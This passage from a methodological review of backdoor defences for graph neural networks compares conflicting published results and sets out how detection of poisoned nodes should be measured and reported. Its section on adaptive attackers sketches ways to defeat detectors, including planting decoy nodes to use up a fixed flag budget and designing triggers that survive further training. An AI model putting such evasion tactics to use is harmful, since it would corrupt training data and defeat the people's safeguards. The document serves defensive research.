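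According to the abstract, attacks with success rates of 80% or more lower clean accuracy by over ten percentage points. The detailed results are less favourable to the defence, since some successful attacks left accuracy close to that of the undefended model. But these attacks are conspicuous. The largest would add 16,000 trigger nodes to a training graph of about 2,170 nodes, and Yang and colleagues suggest that simple checks on the number of links or neighbourhood size might catch them.

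## What a fair measurement of detection must specify

Published results for the same defence can differ enough to support opposite conclusions. The table gives attack success rates (ASR, in percent) on Cora from three papers that tested OD against GTA and Prune against DPGBA.

| Paper | Target nodes | OD against GTA | Prune against DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 0.04 | 91.82 |
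| Pan and Chen | 40 | 59.56 | 20.81 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 98.49 | 91.74 |

Judging by the first row, OD stops GTA completely. Judging by the last, it does nothing.

### What could explain the gaps

Without a defence, GTA succeeded on 98% to 100% of triggered nodes in all three papers, so the strength of the attack does not explain the difference. The attack budget also explains little, at least for the first two rows, because the papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Pan and Chen both used 40 target nodes with three-node triggers.

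One documented difference is when the defence runs. Yang and colleagues applied OD and Prune only during training, although both can also clean the test graph. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they did so too. Their rate of 0.04% suggests that they did, since even a model with no backdoor would normally have a higher rate.

Tuning also differed. Zhang and colleagues tuned every method on a validation set, while Yang and colleagues first tuned the attacks to be strong. Nobody has measured how much either choice affected these results.

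Some of the averages may mix runs in which the defence worked with runs in which it failed completely, though this is conjecture. Pan and Chen averaged five runs. Three complete failures would give an ASR of 59.9% for OD against GTA, very close to the 59.56% they reported. On PubMed, they reported exactly 40.00% for the same pair, which two failures would explain. Prune's 20.81% against DPGBA is close to what one failure would give.

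The triggers may also have differed. On OGB-arxiv, with 565 target nodes in both papers, DPGBA's success rate against Prune was 90.47% in Zhang and colleagues' paper and 0.16% in Pan and Chen's. A mixture of good and bad runs cannot produce a gap that wide. DPGBA's trigger nodes in Pan and Chen's paper were very unlike their neighbours, so Prune should have cut many of their edges. Zhang and colleagues may have used triggers that resembled their neighbours more closely, or a lower pruning threshold.

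Detection scores would narrow this down. Low recall in the test that left an ASR of 98.49% would mean that OD missed the triggers in the training graph, while high recall would mean that OD found them and GTA's triggers worked anyway.

### Which items count as poisoned

Recall and precision can change a lot with the unit being counted, even when the detector flags the same nodes. Suppose a graph has ten target nodes, each with a three-node trigger attached by one edge. A detector flags 30 nodes: three target nodes, eight trigger nodes that link directly to a target, four other trigger nodes and 15 clean nodes. Each row below excludes flags on poisoned nodes of any kind other than the one being counted.

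| Nodes that count as poisoned | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Target nodes | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| All trigger nodes | 12 of 30 (40%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Directly attached trigger nodes | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Target and trigger nodes | 15 of 40 (38%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Precision for target nodes would fall from 17% to 10% if flags on trigger nodes counted as errors. A paper therefore has to state which kind of poisoned node it counts and how it treats flags on the other kind.

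The most useful unit to count depends on the repair. A defence that deletes triggers needs to find the directly attached nodes, and in this example it would disconnect eight of the ten triggers. A defence that trains against false labels needs to find the target nodes, and it would find only three.

Scores for detecting edges or whole graphs are not comparable with scores for detecting nodes. For example, the detector from Downer and colleagues searches collections in which poisoned graphs are far more common than target nodes usually are in a training graph.

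### Which nodes the detector searches

The false positive rate depends on which clean nodes are counted. RIGBD's published scores for UGBA on OGB-arxiv correspond to about 540 correct flags and 21 false ones. If a tenth of the clean training nodes have labels, the false positive rate is 0.16% among labelled nodes but 0.016% among all training nodes. Precision is 96% in both cases, because RIGBD never flags unlabelled nodes.

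A paper also has to state whether the pool comes from the training graph or the test graph. Triggers are more common in the test graph, so the same detector looks far more precise there.

### Setting the threshold without knowledge of the attack

A defender has to choose every setting before knowing whether an attack has occurred. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their validation set contained triggered nodes. If it did, they tuned their settings with information no real defender would have.

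More settings make this problem worse. Pan and Chen list nine possible values for each of two weights in CoGBD's detector, ten for the temperature and eleven for the strength of suppression, which makes 8,910 combinations. Against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, target-node recall rose as they increased the two weights, but a defender could not see that improvement.

Choosing a setting after seeing its score also exaggerates performance. A detector that finds each of ten target nodes with 80% probability, independently, will find all ten in about 11% of runs. If researchers try ten settings that all perform this well, run each once and keep the best result, they have about a 68% chance of reporting perfect recall.

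One remedy is to choose the detector's settings on some graphs and attacks and test them on others. A defender can do something similar by planting triggers in a copy of the graph and tuning the detector to find them. The resulting settings may not work well against an unfamiliar attack, but choosing them this way requires only information the defender has.

### Separating the ranking from the cutoff

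Because detectors use different cutoff rules, comparing their recall alone favours those that flag more nodes. If CoGBD's 3% refers to the full graph, it flags roughly 5,100 nodes under UGBA on OGB-arxiv, about nine times as many as RIGBD.

Researchers can compare detectors' rankings more fairly by having every detector flag the same number of nodes. If that number equals the number of poisoned nodes, recall and precision are equal. Only someone who planted the attack knows that number, so this cutoff measures the quality of the scores rather than of a complete defence.

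Average precision summarises the whole ranking:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of poisoned nodes and $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th poisoned node, counting from the top. In the ten-node example used earlier to explain RIGBD, the five target nodes were at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, so average precision is 87%.

In the altered version of that example, with a clean outlier at the top, average precision falls to 65%, and RIGBD's recall and precision both fall to zero. The scores are still useful, but the rule for turning them into flags has failed.

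This distinction would help explain why RIGBD did so badly in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Low average precision would point to its scores as the cause, and high average precision would point to its stopping rule. A full precision-recall curve is better still, since it lets readers compare detectors at whatever recall they need, but it does not replace precision and recall at the cutoff the defence uses.

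### How uncertain small counts are

Finding nine of ten target nodes gives a recall of 90%, but the detector's long-run recall could be much lower. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured share, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

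| Target nodes found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| 144 of 160 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| 509 of 565 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

The same formula works for precision, with the number of flagged nodes as $n$. With ten target nodes on Cora, a difference between 80% and 90% in a single run is one node, which is almost no evidence about which detector is better.

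Repeating the experiment helps, but less than it might seem. Five runs with ten target nodes each provide 50 target nodes, and finding 45 of them gives an interval of 79% to 96%. That interval assumes the 50 results are independent, but nodes in the same run share a graph, a trigger generator and a trained detector, so the detector may find all of them or none.

If four runs are perfect and the detector finds nothing in a fifth, treating this as 40 independent successes out of 50 gives an interval of 67% to 89%. But if each run can only succeed or fail as a whole, the evidence is four successes out of five, and the interval is 38% to 96%. Publishing the result of every run would let readers tell these situations apart.

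### Runs that flag nothing

Precision is undefined when a detector flags nothing, so researchers have to decide what to do with such a run when they average several.

Suppose a detector flags exactly the ten target nodes in each of four runs and nothing in the fifth. Recall averages 80%. Precision also averages 80% if the researchers count the empty run as zero, but 100% if they leave it out. The second figure describes the flags better, since all 40 were correct.

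Counting the empty run as zero also treats it like a run in which every flag was wrong. The backdoor survives in both cases, but only wrong flags make the defence delete clean nodes or train against correct labels. The Python library scikit-learn returns zero with a warning by default, so researchers may adopt this convention without meaning to.

Leaving out empty runs favors a detector that rarely flags anything, so the number of empty runs should appear next to the average.

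Even when precision is defined in every run, researchers can combine the results in two ways. Suppose 10 of 10 flags are correct in one run and 10 of 40 in another. Averaging the two precisions, which weights each run equally, gives 62.5%. Pooling the flags, which weights each flag equally, gives 20 out of 50, or 40%.

### Small attacks and graphs without an attack

An attacker may have little reason to use a large budget. When Zhang and colleagues ran DPGBA on Cora without a defence, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with ten target nodes and 99.1% with 160. The larger attack also lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 80.0%, which might make a defender suspicious. A detector tested only on the larger attack could miss the smaller one, which a careful attacker would prefer.

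Tests should include several attack budgets, down to the point where the attack stops working, and graphs without an attack. On attack-free graphs, the useful result is how many nodes the defense flags. Zhang and colleagues wrote that RIGBD rarely selects nodes on such graphs but did not publish a count.

A few attack-free runs cannot rule out frequent false alarms. A detector that raises false alarms on 45% of clean graphs would still raise none in five runs about one time in 20. It takes 59 runs without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%.

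Even a 5% false-positive rate could be too high if attacks are rare. If one training graph in 100 contains a backdoor, and a detector flags 95% of attacked graphs and 5% of clean ones, only 16% of the graphs it flags will contain one. This is the same precision problem that arises when detecting attacked nodes.

### Attackers who know the cutoff rule

Adaptive attacks usually try to lower the scores of poisoned nodes, but an attacker can also target the cutoff. CoGBD flags a fixed share of the nodes, so an attacker could add isolated decoys with extremely unusual features to use up the flags. On Cora with the usual budget, about 90 decoys would be enough if they all outscored the real trigger and target nodes.

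An attacker could exploit RIGBD's reliance on the top-ranked node by planting one decoy with a stronger trigger and a different label from the real target nodes. If the decoy ranked first and the real target nodes came next, RIGBD would stop after flagging only the decoy. This attack might not work in practice.

A report of an adaptive test needs to state whether the attacker knows the scoring method, the cutoff rule, the repair or all three. It also needs to give the attack's success rate without a defence, because evading a detector is of little use to an attacker if the changes made to evade it stop the trigger from working.

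### Why attack success cannot stand in for recall

A defense can reach a low ASR even if its detector misses most of the poisoned nodes. RIGBD's repair, for example, worked with a recall of 17.4%. ASR can also stay high with full recall, as when DPGBA still succeeded on most triggered Flickr nodes after SimGuard had found every trigger in the training graph.

The ASR can vary widely even without a detector. Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, trained different models on poisoned versions of PubMed. GTA succeeded on 88.8% of triggered nodes with an ordinary GCN, but on 31.5% with GRACE, which first learns without labels from altered copies of the graph. The rate was 21.3% with GraphPrompt, which adapts a pre-trained model by training a small additional input.

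These tests did not remove any poisoned nodes. The triggers transferred badly to other ways of training. Clean accuracy was also much lower, at 62.2% with GRACE and 37.7% with GraphPrompt, compared with 85.1% for the GCN. With three classes, attack success rates of 20% to 30% may not reflect a backdoor.

Further training can have a similar effect. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight graph backdoor attacks on a model that learned 35 tasks one after another. The attacks weakened as the model learned new tasks, again without any detection. They warn that this creates a "false sense of security", because an attacker can design a trigger to survive later training. Their own attack does this by making the poisoned updates resemble those the model needs to retain for its original task.

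### Why clean accuracy cannot stand in for precision

Clean accuracy depends on both the number of false alarms and how much each one affects the model's predictions. Deleting a few redundant papers from a citation graph may change no test predictions, while training against the correct label of one influential paper may change several.

Precision and clean accuracy were only loosely related in RIGBD's results against one-node UGBA triggers. On CiteSeer, Zhang and colleagues measured 98.7% precision, but clean accuracy was 73.2%, down from 74.7% for the undefended model. On Cora, precision was lower, at 92.9%, but clean accuracy was 83.7%, up from 82.2% for the undefended model. Random variation may account for much of both changes, since 1.5 percentage points on Cora is only about four test nodes per run.

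### What a review of 183 defence papers found

Many of these problems are common in backdoor research generally. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences, and ran more than 3,000 experiments.

About 58% of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker. Papers reported the attack success rate (ASR) for roughly 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%, respectively. They reported execution times for about 5% of the defences. Most papers did not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

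The experiments show why that omission matters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, undefended models were about 80% accurate without an attack. Eleven of 13 defences lowered average accuracy to 72% or less, and one of them, AIBD, lowered it to below 4%. AIBD also had an ASR of almost zero at low poisoning rates, but the defended models were too inaccurate to be useful.

Results also varied between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one attack on CIFAR-100 ten times with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. This makes it more plausible that some of the five-run averages for graph defences combine successful and failed runs.

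They ran each defence with its default settings and measured how consistent its ASR was across datasets, using the average distance between the ASR on each dataset and the mean over all datasets. But a defence that consistently fails can also have a low value. Applied to Yang and colleagues' results for RIGBD, the measure gives 47 points for UGBA, which RIGBD stopped on two of four graphs, and only 11 for DPGBA, which it stopped on none.

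The review recommends publishing code, testing varied attacks, always including an adaptive attacker, and measuring accuracy without an attack. It also recommends reporting how much results vary across repeated runs and putting the same effort into tuning every defence compared.

This advice carries over to graphs, but the evidence behind it comes mostly from other data. The 183 papers include at least four on graphs, among them those on RIGBD and DShield, but all the experiments used images. Default settings may be less suitable for graphs. Prune, for example, needs a much higher similarity threshold on OGB-arxiv than on Cora, so a rule such as "delete the least similar 10% of edges" would transfer better than a fixed threshold.

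The recommendations also leave out several choices that matter for node detectors, including the unit, the pool and how to treat undefined precision. Abad and colleagues consider a poisoning rate of 0.5% subtle, but target nodes usually make up an even smaller share of the training nodes on OGB-arxiv and Flickr.

### How the graph defences compare

The table summarises what researchers reported when they introduced each defence. Liu and colleagues later measured recall and precision for Prune and OD.

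| Defence | Items flagged | Cutoff rule | Recall reported | Precision reported | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | Edges | Similarity threshold, about 10% of edges | No | No | Accuracy measured |
| SimGuard | Trigger nodes | Dense clusters, then the largest gap in scores | Yes | Yes | Always flags at least one node |
| OD | Nodes of any kind | Top 3% | No | No | Accuracy measured; always flags 3% |
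| MAD | Nodes and edges | Top 1% or 3% for each cue | No | No | Always flags a fixed share |
| Randomised smoothing | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Flags nothing |
| RIGBD | Target nodes | Two nodes in a row with other labels | Yes | Yes | Accuracy measured; always flags at least one node |
| Downer and colleagues' detector | Whole graphs | Number of positive metrics | F1 only | F1 only | Every test includes clean graphs |
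| DShield | Target nodes | Clustering, then a test for unusual classes | F1 on Cora only | F1 on Cora only | False alarm rate not reported |
| CoGBD | Target and trigger nodes | Top 3% | Yes | One plot, for SPEAR on OGB-arxiv | Accuracy measured; always flags 3% |
| PRAETORIAN | Target and trigger nodes | Largest gap, then label rules | Yes | Yes | Accuracy and number of flags measured |

### What a paper should report

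- Which items count as poisoned, with separate scores for target nodes and trigger nodes.
- Which pool the detector searches, how large it is and how many poisoned items it contains.
- The cutoff rule, and what information the researchers used to choose each setting.
- True positives, false positives and false negatives for every run, including runs with no flags.
- A precision-recall curve or average precision, alongside the scores at the actual cutoff.
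- Results for several attack budgets, including the smallest at which the attack still works.
- The number of flags on unattacked graphs, and the number of runs behind it.
- Results against an attacker who knows both the scores and the cutoff rule.
- Attack success and clean accuracy with and without the defence, and whether the defence also runs at test time.
- The success rate of the same triggers on a model trained without them.
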